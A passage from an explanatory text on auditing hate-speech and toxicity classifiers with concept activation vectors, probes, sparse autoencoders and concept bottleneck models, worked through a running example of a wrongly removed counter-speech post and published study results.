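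Any set of examples produces a vector, even if the examples have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random examples, and accept a concept only if its average share differs significantly from 0.5. They also tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They trained four networks on photographs with printed captions, varying the captions' reliability between networks, and then measured how well each network did on photographs without captions. The concept scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture. People who tried to judge this reliance from heatmaps were right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

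### Measuring false global sufficiency

A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text that contains the concept has that label. Describing a group as disgusting is not sufficient for hate speech, as the running post shows. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) measured how far three public classifiers treat such descriptions as sufficient. All three use RoBERTa and are named here after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval.

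The researchers first took 280 HateCheck sentences that contain the concept. Half are hateful, such as "Immigrants are disgusting", and half object to such remarks, as the running post does. Their measure is

false sufficiency = 1 − area under the curve of accuracy against threshold,

with thresholds from 0 to 1. Because the halves are equal in size, this works out as

½ − ½ × (mean score of the hateful half − mean score of the objecting half).

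False sufficiency is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that gives both halves the same average score. It would be 0.485 for the running post and its version without "stop", given their invented scores of 0.91 and 0.94.

The concept test needed no labelled sentences. Nejadgholi and colleagues made sentences by combining HateCheck's seven groups with just under 400 disgust and anger words from an existing lexicon. They fitted each separator on 50 of these sentences and 200 random tweets, and measured sensitivities on 2,000 tweets. The figures in brackets are for random concepts.

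| Classifier | False sufficiency | Share | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

By the simplified formula, TweetEval gave hateful sentences and objections the same average score, to within rounding. The other two classifiers' averages differed by only 0.18 and 0.20. A classifier that flags nothing could also produce a figure of 0.50, but at most of the thresholds all three flagged the majority of both the hateful sentences and the objections.

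The size ranked the three classifiers in the same order as false sufficiency did, while the share did not distinguish the Jigsaw classifier from the TweetEval one. This is weak support for the size, because the Civil Comments and Jigsaw classifiers differ by only 0.01 in both size and false sufficiency. In effect, the size only identified the worst of the three classifiers, which a random ranking would do one time in three.

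A second experiment used groups such as doctors and teachers and looked at four emotions separately, with 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences for each.

| Emotion | False sufficiency: Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval | Size: Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
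| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Both measures rank TweetEval as the worst classifier, and Nejadgholi and colleagues describe them as agreeing. But the measures rank the other two classifiers in opposite orders for every emotion. For both of these classifiers, the size is also largest for disgust, where false sufficiency is smallest. The sentences may be part of the reason, since the abusive and harmless ones use different words ("trash" and "vindictive", for example) and a classifier could separate them by vocabulary alone.

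The researchers warn against treating the concept scores as absolute and recommend using them only to compare classifiers. Such comparisons are still risky because classifiers work on different scales. For example, doubling both of a classifier's totals would double every sensitivity without changing which total is larger. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), an audit of software that grades spoken English, partly corrects for differences in scale by scaling each concept vector by the average length of the network's own vectors.

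Another problem is that sentences like "Immigrants are vile" are themselves hateful, so a classifier that applied the rule perfectly should also respond to this concept. Kim and colleagues describe a variant that suits the running post better, a *relative* vector, which comes from separating two concepts from each other instead of separating one from random text. If one set contains attacks and the other contains objections to the same attacks, both include the group and the insult, and they differ mostly in stance. If the classifier uses stance, moving a post toward the objections should clearly lower its hate total.

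### New kinds of abuse, and praise

The method can also indicate whether an old classifier will recognise abuse that emerged after its training. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) studied anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic using two collections of tweets. In one, 85 percent of the abusive tweets were explicit, with insults or profanity. In the other, only 8 percent were explicit, and most of the abusive tweets resembled "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". A classifier trained on older Wikipedia comments reached an F1 of 0.69 on the mostly explicit collection and 0.27 on the mostly implicit one.

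The concept scores matched this gap, although each concept required only 100 example tweets. The Wikipedia classifier had a share of 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse and 0.00 for implicit abuse from the second collection. A classifier trained on that collection had shares of 0.90 for the explicit abuse and 0.87 for the implicit abuse, but 0.00 for hate speech in general.

A concept could have had an effect despite these zeros. When the researchers fitted separators, the results varied too much with the choice of random sentences to be reproducible. They instead averaged the vectors of five concept examples without subtracting the average for ordinary text, so the result includes whatever all tweets have in common. Random tweets also got a share of 0.00, so this common part evidently lowered the abuse total. As an invented example, if the common part contributed −0.10 to a sensitivity and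 implicit abuse contributed 0.06, the sum would be −0.04, and the share would not reflect the concept's effect.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then used the method to choose new training data. They built vectors from two explicit examples and one new post, and called the resulting average share the post's *degree of explicitness*. An implicit post pulls the vector away from explicit abuse and lowers the share. The table shows the results of adding posts from the mostly implicit collection to the Wikipedia training data.

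| Added posts | F1 on mostly implicit abuse | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest degree of explicitness | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest classifier confidence | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The researchers picked the best quantities by looking at test results, so the figures somewhat overstate performance. But choosing by explicitness beat choosing by confidence at five of the six quantities they tried and roughly matched it at the sixth. Improved accuracy on new posts is better evidence for the method than agreement between two explanations.

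Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, tested how a toxicity classifier responds to praise. With sentences like "They are terrible", the share for the toxic label was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones, and 0 for neutral and positive ones. When the subject was gay people, Black people or Muslims instead of "they", sensitivity stayed high even for very positive adjectives, so "Black people are wonderful" would push a post toward the toxic label. When the subject was disabled people, the classifier did not respond even to very negative adjectives. Its developers had specifically trained it to make fewer mistakes on harmless sentences that name groups. The push toward the toxic label may be too small to carry a harmless sentence over the threshold, so a test that counts only wrong decisions could miss it.

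### Present in the network but unused

The linear separator in step 3 is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from another network's vectors. A probe's accuracy shows whether the network encodes the property, but not whether the network uses it. The later steps may not use the property, and the probe may have found something that merely accompanies it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), probes for 50 concepts in three language models had average accuracies above 99 percent. The concepts are therefore easy to read from the models' vectors, but these accuracies don't show whether any of them affects an answer.

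For the running post, the repair depends on whether the network fails to recognise objections or recognises them without using that information. Suppose a probe separates objections from attacks with 96 percent accuracy, but moving posts along the probe's direction hardly changes the hate total. The network then recognises objections, but its classifying step hardly uses that information, so retraining that step on counter-speech might be enough. If the probe did no better than chance, the engineers would probably have to retrain the whole network.

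Measuring sensitivity as well as probe accuracy helps, but only if the probe has found the right direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why it often has not. They study probes that predict a number by ordinary regression. Along each independent direction in which the network's vectors vary, the probe's weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

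where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, λ is 0. A direction along which the vectors hardly vary then has a tiny denominator, and a small accidental covariance can give it an enormous weight.

Emneby and colleagues tested probes for people's years of birth in the language model Llama-2-7B. To test each probe's direction, they took its value from a prompt about one person, put it into a prompt about another, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. The probe without a penalty read birth years most accurately, with an error of 0.067 compared with 0.251 for a probe with a well-chosen penalty. But in the swapping test its error was 13.7, the same as with no swap, while the penalised probe's was 7.1. A direction trained to succeed at swapping had an error of 6.4. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty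 by the results of such interventions.

An engineer could apply the same test to stance by taking the value along the "objection" direction from "You have to call immigrants disgusting" and putting it into the vector for the running post. If the classifier uses that direction, the hate total should rise. *Amnesic probing* instead removes the property and checks whether decisions change, which tests whether the classifier needs it. Removal can also damage other information, so the engineer should compare its effect with that of removing a random direction.

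### Choosing the examples and checking the direction

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept the auditor intended. If most of the objections contain "stop", the vector may represent only that word. The auditor should therefore include hateful sentences with "stop" among the contrasting examples, and check the separator on objections worded differently. Templates like those in *Towards Procedural Fairness* control the wording tightly, but they test only one grammatical form.

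Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that the vector can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of random examples. An auditor should therefore try several sets of random examples and report how much the results vary. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) cites evidence that noise can pull a separator's weights away from the concept and that a pattern-based vector follows the concept better. The simplest pattern-based vector is the average of the concept examples minus the average of the others.

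More examples don't always make the share stable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that when a concept has almost no effect, its sensitivities lie close to 0 and tiny changes in the vector flip their signs. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

smooth share = average of Φ(α × S),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at S = 0, and α sets how steeply it rises. In the case of five posts above, changing the one negative sensitivity from −0.05 to 0.01 raises the ordinary share from 0.8 to 1. With α = 10, the smooth share rises only from 0.76 to 0.81.

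Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. People object to hate by giving orders, by quoting it with a comment or by mocking it, and a network may represent these in different regions that no flat boundary can separate from other text. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a method that learns a curved region instead. If a curved boundary classifies held-out examples much better than a flat one, the auditor should use the curved region or split the concept into narrower ones and test each. Nejadgholi and colleagues list the assumption of linearity as a limitation of their 2023 study.

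### Recent work on toxicity and moderation models

The closest work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses concept representations to improve or steer models rather than to audit them. *HatePrototypes* (2025) builds a prototype of each class from as few as 50 examples and classifies posts by their similarity to these prototypes. This improved open moderation models' results on both explicit and implicit hate, which suggests that the models' vectors contain information that their own classifications don't fully reflect. *NEAT* (2025) constructs a vector for "hate" from 2,000 Wikipedia comments to locate the relevant neurons in GPT-2, and *CausalDetox* (2026) looks for the attention components that make a language model produce toxic text. Both papers study models that generate text, so their findings may not apply to classifiers.

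*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) adds layers of learned concepts to a toxicity detector, freezes the detector and those layers, and then trains a small set of gates that strengthen or weaken each concept. The training rewards gates that keep the original verdicts while making the output change less when someone swaps one group's name for another. Nobody names the concepts in advance, so an engineer can weaken a harmful one without knowing what it stands for.

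## Naming the features the network has learned by itself

An auditor who tests whether a classifier responds to words of disgust about a group won't discover that it also relies on, say, the length of the post. To find features that nobody thought to test for, researchers split the network's activity into parts and try to work out what each part represents. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large list that it has learned.

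### Why single neurons are hard to name

A single neuron, meaning one of the numbers in the network's vectors, often doesn't match any one concept. An engineer who collects the posts for which that number is highest and looks for what they have in common may find a mix of insults, recipes and legal citations. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

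Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. "Disgust" has the direction (0.5, 0.87), "cooking" has (0.5, −0.87) and "football" has (−1, 0). The first neuron is at 0.5 for both a post about disgust and a post about cooking, so it can't be named after either. The two neurons together still distinguish the three topics. But a post with all three features at equal strength would give (0, 0), the same as a post with none. The arrangement works only because most features are absent from most posts, and a sparse autoencoder uses this to separate the features again.

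### Encoder, decoder and loss

The *encoder* turns the network's vector h into a much longer list of activations, z. It typically multiplies h by learned weights, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the vector from the activations:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each d is the learned direction of one feature and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

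loss = average of [ |h − ĥ|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …) ].

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises every activation, so the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty on activations also makes the remaining ones too small, so many newer designs use a learned threshold, or keep only the k largest activations and drop the penalty.

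An autoencoder's loss does not reward features for matching human concepts. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model from Alibaba, to turn vectors of 2,048 numbers into lists of 20,480 features. As k rose from 20 to 2,000, the reconstruction error at one location in the network fell from 0.0346 to 0.0004. *Safe-SAIL* could connect 366 features with its safety topics at k = 20 and 1,160 at k = 200, but none at k = 2,000, so an auditor who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction would have had no safety features to name.

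### An audit of the running post

An audit with a sparse autoencoder usually takes five steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on the classifier's vectors, or obtain a published one. A published autoencoder fits only the model and layer it was trained on, so one made for Google's Gemma 2 is no use for a platform's BERT classifier.
2. Run labelled posts through it, combine each feature's activations over the words of a post, and fit a simple classifier that adds up weight × activation.
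3. Name the features that contribute most, using the texts that activate them most strongly.
4. Test each name on new texts, including ones that nearly fit it.
5. Switch features off and measure how the score changes.

For the running post, the result might look like this (all values are invented or follow from invented ones).

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Score with the feature switched off |
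|---|---|---|---|---|
| "disgust" | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| "immigrants" | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "telling someone to stop" | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 | 0.93 |

With a bias of −0.49, the total is −0.49 + 2.20 + 0.90 − 0.30 = 2.31, which gives the score of 0.91. The classifier does have a feature for objections, and its weight is negative, as the rule requires, but the feature is barely active for this post. If its activation had been 2.0, the total would have been −0.39 and the score 0.40. An activation above about 0.82 would have kept the post up.

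Word-level explanations couldn't have shown this. They gave "stop" a value close to zero, which might mean that the classifier has learned no feature for objections. Because it does have one, the engineers would instead investigate why that feature responds so weakly to "You have to stop calling", perhaps because the training posts contained few objections in that form.

However, the sum explains the new classifier from step 2, not the one that removed the post. When the engineer blanked out "stop" earlier, the platform's classifier gave 0.93, the same score as in the table. But it gave 0.13 without "disgusting" and 0.43 without "immigrants", whereas the new classifier gives 0.53 and 0.80 with the matching features switched off. Blanking out a word may change several features at once, which could account for part of the difference. Like LIME's linear model, the new classifier has no term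 for the joint effect of the two words. The engineer therefore has to test the explanation on the original network.

### What studies of classification have found

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, carried out the second step on a large scale, using published autoencoders for three Gemma 2 models, with 16,384 to 131,072 features each. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens, recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values. If the activations in the table are such sums, this threshold would turn "disgust" and "immigrants" into 1 and "telling someone to stop" into 0, as if the post contained no objection.

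Their tasks included toxicity detection in several languages, but they list no hate-speech dataset. They conclude that autoencoder features outperform the network's own vectors, yet their full results for toxicity show almost no difference. Across two models and three layers, the features had a higher F1 on the original texts in three of six comparisons and a lower one in the other three, with no gap larger than 0.014. In the comparison with the highest scores, the features reached 0.794 and the vectors 0.792. In another experiment that varied the amount of training data, they report 0.85–0.90 for the features and 0.80–0.85 for the vectors, so the advantage depends on the setting.

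Their results across languages bear more directly on whether the features are concepts. A feature that stood for toxicity as people understand it should work in any language the model knows. A classifier trained on English features reached an F1 of 0.888 on Russian texts but only 0.592 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.973 and 0.856 for classifiers trained in those languages. The twenty most useful features for English included about two of the top twenty for Chinese (an overlap of 0.06, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list) and about eight of the top twenty for Russian. Many of the features that predict toxicity therefore seem specific to a language, or to the way people collected the texts in it.

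Another approach is to train the autoencoder for the classification task itself. ClassifSAE, which Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, attaches a classifier to the autoencoder and adds a penalty that limits how often features are active. They compared it with an ordinary autoencoder and three other ways of extracting concepts, and report that its features had more effect on decisions and were easier to interpret. The abstract describes the tasks only as sentence-classification benchmarks, without mentioning hate speech or toxicity. Training for the task should make the features more relevant to the decision, but it also makes them depend on the labels, so they may reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

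In *Safe-SAIL*, which concentrates on naming features, Weng and colleagues named 1,758 of them in four areas: pornography, politics, violence and terror. Hate speech is not one of these areas, although some features for insults or extremist language would presumably be useful to a moderator. Their method of choosing which features to name would carry over easily to hate speech. They assembled 10,000 pairs of texts, each made up of a text with a concept and a version that a language model had rewritten to remove it. They then computed each feature's precision (the share of the texts activating it that had the concept) and recall (the share of the texts with the concept that activated it).

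Suppose an engineer pairs 100 objections to hate with rewritten versions that no longer object, and the feature named "telling someone to stop" is active for 30 of the objections and 5 of the rewrites (invented figures). Its precision would be 0.86 and its recall 0.30, so the name would be roughly right, but the feature would miss most of the speech it is named after.

### How features get their names, and how names go wrong

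A person can read the texts that activate a few dozen features, but not those for 20,000. Researchers therefore give a language model a sample of the texts that activate each feature most strongly and ask it for a short description of the feature. To check the description, they have a language model use it to predict which parts of other texts will activate the feature, then correlate the predictions with the real activations. Weng and colleagues cut the cost of this check by 55 percent by asking whether each segment of a text would activate the feature, instead of asking about every token.

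The quality of the names depends heavily on the model that writes them. In one comparison, descriptions by DeepSeek-R1 had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' real activations, those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.29 and those by QwQ-32B 0.19. Even 0.33 is low, because a description with that correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in when and how strongly the feature is active.

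*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that some features had the wrong names. For each dataset, the paper identified the single feature that best separated the two classes, scored by the chance that a random positive example activates the feature more strongly than a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. One feature scored 0.989 at distinguishing places in Italy from places elsewhere, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the texts used to generate that description contained many Italian surnames.

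A description can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, mentions tests in which one description matched several unrelated features. It also cites work in which autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights got similar interpretability scores to those fitted to trained networks in several settings. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the names describe something the network learned.

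The survey recommends testing names on hard negatives, texts that resemble the concept but lack it. For the feature "disgust", an engineer could try "The soup was disgusting", "Immigrants are vile" and "I find your attitude to immigrants disgusting". If only "Immigrants are vile" activates it, "contempt for a group" would be a better name, and the feature would be much closer to what the rule prohibits. If all three do, the feature that contributes most to the classifier's output responds to disgust regardless of who is disgusted by what.

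### Features that predict by chance or for the wrong reason

With so many features, some will differ between hateful and harmless posts by chance. If none of 16,384 features were related to hate speech, about 820 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5 percent level. An engineer should choose features on one set of posts and check them on another. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels also helps, because it shows how well the best feature would score by chance.

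Testing a feature on new posts from the same source doesn't help when the pattern it tracks is real but irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated ChatGPT's text from human text with a value of 0.82 and was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. For three sets of news categories, the best feature had a value of about 0.99 but reflected the length of the text. If the hateful posts in a platform's training data came from a forum where people write short messages, a feature that tracks length could rank high in an audit. It would reflect a real pattern in the data, and possibly in the classifier, but its automatic name might not mention length.

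The features identified as important also depend on the selection method. Gallifant and colleagues picked the twenty most useful features for detecting toxicity in two ways, by their weights in the trained classifier and by how much their average activation differed between toxic and harmless texts. The two lists overlapped less as the amount of training data grew, and eventually shared no features. Features often carry overlapping information, so both lists may support accurate classification. A moderator given one list as the classifier's reasons would not know that an equally defensible list contained entirely different features.

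### Features that stay silent when they should not

A feature is named from the texts that activate it, so its name gives no information about texts that should activate it but don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss such texts. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts, asked it to write ten similar ones, and recorded the share of new texts that activated the feature. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, because a new text could then fail to activate it simply because the description was inaccurate.

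They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features in their sample that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active for half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active for a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were similar to the originals, people compared them without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79 percent of the texts that did not activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, and 83 percent of those that did.

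The sample favours easy cases, so the six percent figure offers limited reassurance. Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were too rare to supply 15 examples in two million tokens or that depended on a longer context. These two filters removed 79 percent of the features at this autoencoder size. A feature for objections to hate would probably be rare in general web text and need context, so the filters could easily exclude it. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, which is a problem because larger ones offer finer concepts.

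One known cause is *absorption*. If a general feature and a more specific one often occur together, the autoencoder incurs a smaller activity penalty by using only the specific one. A "mathematics" feature can be inactive for a text about algebra because the "algebra" feature covers it. In the running post, "telling someone to stop" might be weak because the autoencoder has a separate feature for "objecting to name-calling". An engineer who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network had failed to detect the objection. Before concluding this, the engineer should search all features for any whose activity differs between the running post and "You have to call immigrants disgusting", and run a concept test for stance on the network's full vectors.

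A feature can also fail when the text is translated. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its score fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase itself. Misspelled slurs and coded terms may well cause similar failures.

### Comparison with simpler methods

If autoencoder features captured the concepts a network uses, classifiers built on them should do well where data are scarce or labels unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, including detecting hateful tweets, offensive tweets and toxic messages to chatbots. They first picked whichever of five ordinary methods, applied to the network's vectors, did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with a classifier based on autoencoder features added to the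 options.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked the autoencoder features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. Results were similar overall with scarce data and unequal classes. With wrong labels, the features did no better on average than logistic regression on the vectors. These are averages over all the tasks, so they don't rule out an advantage for hate speech.

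In one earlier comparison, classifiers that combined features from every token beat the ordinary methods on 19.6 percent of the datasets, but the ordinary methods used only the last token's vector. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary methods combine tokens too, the figure dropped to 8.7 percent. Gallifant and colleagues had also compared features from all tokens with vectors from the last one. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not fully explain why the two studies disagree, since they also differ in data and in how they select features.

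The features' poor results as a classifier weaken the claim that the autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. The features could still be useful as an explanation, since a readable classifier could be worth a small loss of accuracy.

### Switching a feature off inside the network

In the new classifier, switching off "disgust" just means subtracting 2.20 from the total. To find out whether the platform's network uses the feature, the engineer has to remove it from the network's vector and let the remaining layers run. The simplest way is to replace the vector with the decoder's reconstruction, leaving that feature out. But the reconstruction is never exact, and its errors can change the score on their own. The engineer should instead subtract only the feature's contribution from the original vector:

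h′ = h − z × d.

For "disgust", this means computing h − 2.0 × d, which leaves in place everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose the score falls from 0.91 to 0.62 with this method and to 0.48 with the reconstruction (both results are invented). The larger fall includes damage unrelated to disgust. Comparing the result with that of a random direction is useful here too, and scoring unrelated posts shows whether the change harms the classifier more generally.

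A fall in the score shows that the change had an effect, but the network may not normally work that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example, based on earlier work, in which three numbers represent each text. Later layers compute an output by adding the second and third numbers and ignoring the first. Text A has the vector (2, 0, 1) and text B has (0, 0, 0), so their outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. A researcher then copies A's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B. B's vector becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, matching A's. The test appears to succeed completely, even though the direction does not include the third number. The output changed because the copying used A's first number, which later layers ignore, to set B's second number, which is normally inactive.

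Redundancy can also hide a feature's effect, just as it can hide a word's effect in occlusion. For example, an autoencoder can split disgust into separate features for dirt, disease and moral contempt, and the engineer would then have to switch off all three together to see their combined effect.

### Discovery and proof

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper, states its position in the title, and Lamsiyah and colleagues largely agree. They recommend starting with a classifier trained directly on the network's vectors when the researcher can already specify the concept. They think autoencoders are most useful when a reusable list of fine-grained features helps to find something new.

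The evidence fits this view fairly well. Someone found the full stops in the ChatGPT data by looking at what activated a feature. Kantamneni and colleagues also used a feature for ungrammatical text to find errors in a well-known collection of sentences labelled for grammar. A vote among three language models contradicted a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences the feature matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary classifier trained on the original labels did. A similar feature could be useful in hate-speech data, for instance if it were active for reclaimed slurs that annotators had labelled as hate.

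The advantage for discovery is smaller than it seems, though, because in both cases the researchers later reached the same finding with ordinary logistic regression. Autoencoders mainly made the finding easier to reach, since tools for browsing and naming their features already exist. An autoencoder may also learn no feature for a concept that is very rare in its training texts.

A named feature can therefore suggest what to test when someone challenges a removal, but it is poor evidence by itself. If the classifier has a feature for objections but hardly activates it for "stop calling," objections worded differently should get lower hate-speech scores. An engineer can check this by running "It is wrong to call immigrants disgusting" and a few dozen similar sentences through the platform's own classifier. If they score low, those scores support the finding without relying on the autoencoder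 or on anyone's choice of name.

### What remains unnamed

Many features never get a reliable name. In the sample that Tian and colleagues studied, 714 of 2,061 features scored below 0.9 for interpretability, even after the filters had removed most of the rare ones. Some of these are easy to understand and scored low because of noise, but others may be combinations that people have no word for. A classifier can still give such a feature a large weight.

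The bias of −0.49 in the running example has no name because it doesn't belong to any feature. It sets the score for a post with no active features, which is 0.38 here, and probably depends partly on how common hate speech was in the training data. The difference between the network's vector and its reconstruction also has no name. The remaining layers of the platform's classifier receive the whole vector, including this difference, which could contain some of the information they use to recognise an objection.

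## Using classifiers that give reasons as part of the decision

The methods described so far try to work out what a finished classifier relied on. Engineers can instead build a classifier that gives reasons as part of making its decision. In one design, the classifier scores a list of named concepts and decides from those scores alone. In another, a large language model receives the written policy and the post, and returns a verdict with reasons. Both designs give moderators explanations in familiar terms, but these still need testing, because a concept score can depend on things its name doesn't cover, and a language model can write a sensible reason that played no part in its verdict.

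### Deciding through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a post for each concept on a fixed list, then computes the decision from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020.

Suppose the platform replaces its classifier with a concept bottleneck model that uses three concepts, and the new model also gives the post from our running example a score of 0.91. All figures here are invented or calculated from invented ones.

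| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| names a protected group | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| expresses contempt | 0.90 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| objects to what others say | 0.10 | −4.0 | −0.40 |

With a bias of −0.95, the total is 2.31, which gives a final score of 0.91. A moderator can see at once that the third score is wrong. Correcting it to 1 changes the total to −1.29 and the final score to 0.22, and the post stays up. This recalculation is exact because these weights are the classifier. It also shows the engineer that the weights treat an objection correctly but the first step failed to detect one.

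Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, used adjectives such as "hostile" and "sexist" as the concepts. Social scientists compiled the list, starting from research on hate speech and counter-speech. For each adjective, the software asks Llama 3.1, an open language model, whether the adjective describes the text. It doesn't wait for the answer, which could vary from run to run, but reads off the probability that the answer would begin with some form of "yes":

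score of an adjective = P("Yes") + P("yes") + P("YES") + …

A small network with about 76,000 weights then makes the decision. It multiplies each score by a "relevance gate", a number between 0 and 1 that depends on all the scores, then passes the results through one more hidden layer.

The researchers tested this on five datasets and also combined the adjective scores with XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual relative of BERT. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

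| Task | Adjectives only | XLM-RoBERTa-base | Both combined | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tweets: offensive or not | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| Reddit: overt or covert trolling | 0.693 | 0.645 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| Reddit: hate, counter-speech or neutral | 0.581 | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Counter-speech: which of seven types | 0.630 | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.746 |
| YouTube: counter-speech or not | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.763 | 0.781 |
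| Average | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.696 | 0.713 |

The researchers report an average gain of 1.8 percent for the combination. This matches the difference between 0.678 and 0.696, so it is a gain in points over the smaller plain network. The larger plain network still did better on average, and on three of the five tasks the combination did worse than the adjectives alone. The combination also defeats the purpose of the design, because the text now reaches the decision without passing through the adjectives.

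Accuracy was therefore close to that of an ordinary network, which is a good result for a bottleneck. Results were less encouraging on the task closest to the running example, separating hate, counter-speech and neutral comments. None of the four models scored above 0.581, although random guessing would score about 0.35. The scores were low partly because many of the comments labelled "neutral" are hostile too.

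The explanation shown to a user is also weaker than the design suggests. It lists the ten adjectives with the highest gated scores, but a hidden layer comes after the gate, so a high score doesn't show whether the adjective pushed the decision toward hate, pushed it away, or had no effect. For a neutral-labelled Reddit comment telling someone they have never taken a certain Chicago train line, the list included "condescending", "unfair" and "insulting". "Exclusionary" appeared on the lists for all three example comments that Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues print, one hateful, one counter-speech and one neutral.

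Adding a training penalty that discourages the network from using the same adjective for several classes reduced the overlap but did not remove it, and lowered performance by about 1 percent. Of the eight most relevant adjectives for counter-speech, six were also on the list for neutral comments before the penalty, and four were afterwards.

### When a concept score carries more than its name

*Leakage* occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the named concept. Suppose "expresses contempt" scores 0.90 for "Immigrants are disgusting" and 0.70 for "Accountants are disgusting". Both sentences express the same contempt, so the difference of 0.20 must come from the group mentioned. The second step can use that difference, but a moderator who sees a contempt score of 0.90 would not know that part of it came from the mention of immigrants.

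Training both steps together on the hate label encourages leakage, because the first step lowers the penalty by putting any useful information into the concept scores. The adjective model avoids this because training the classifier doesn't change Llama, but its scores can still respond to things outside the concept. In the hateful example, a user replied with a crude insult about intelligence to a comment containing a sexist remark. Llama was supposed to score only the reply, yet "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" were among the top ten adjectives. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues attribute this to the earlier comment. They suggest that this effect could be useful for classifying whole conversations, but it would be much less useful to someone whose reply a platform had removed as sexist.

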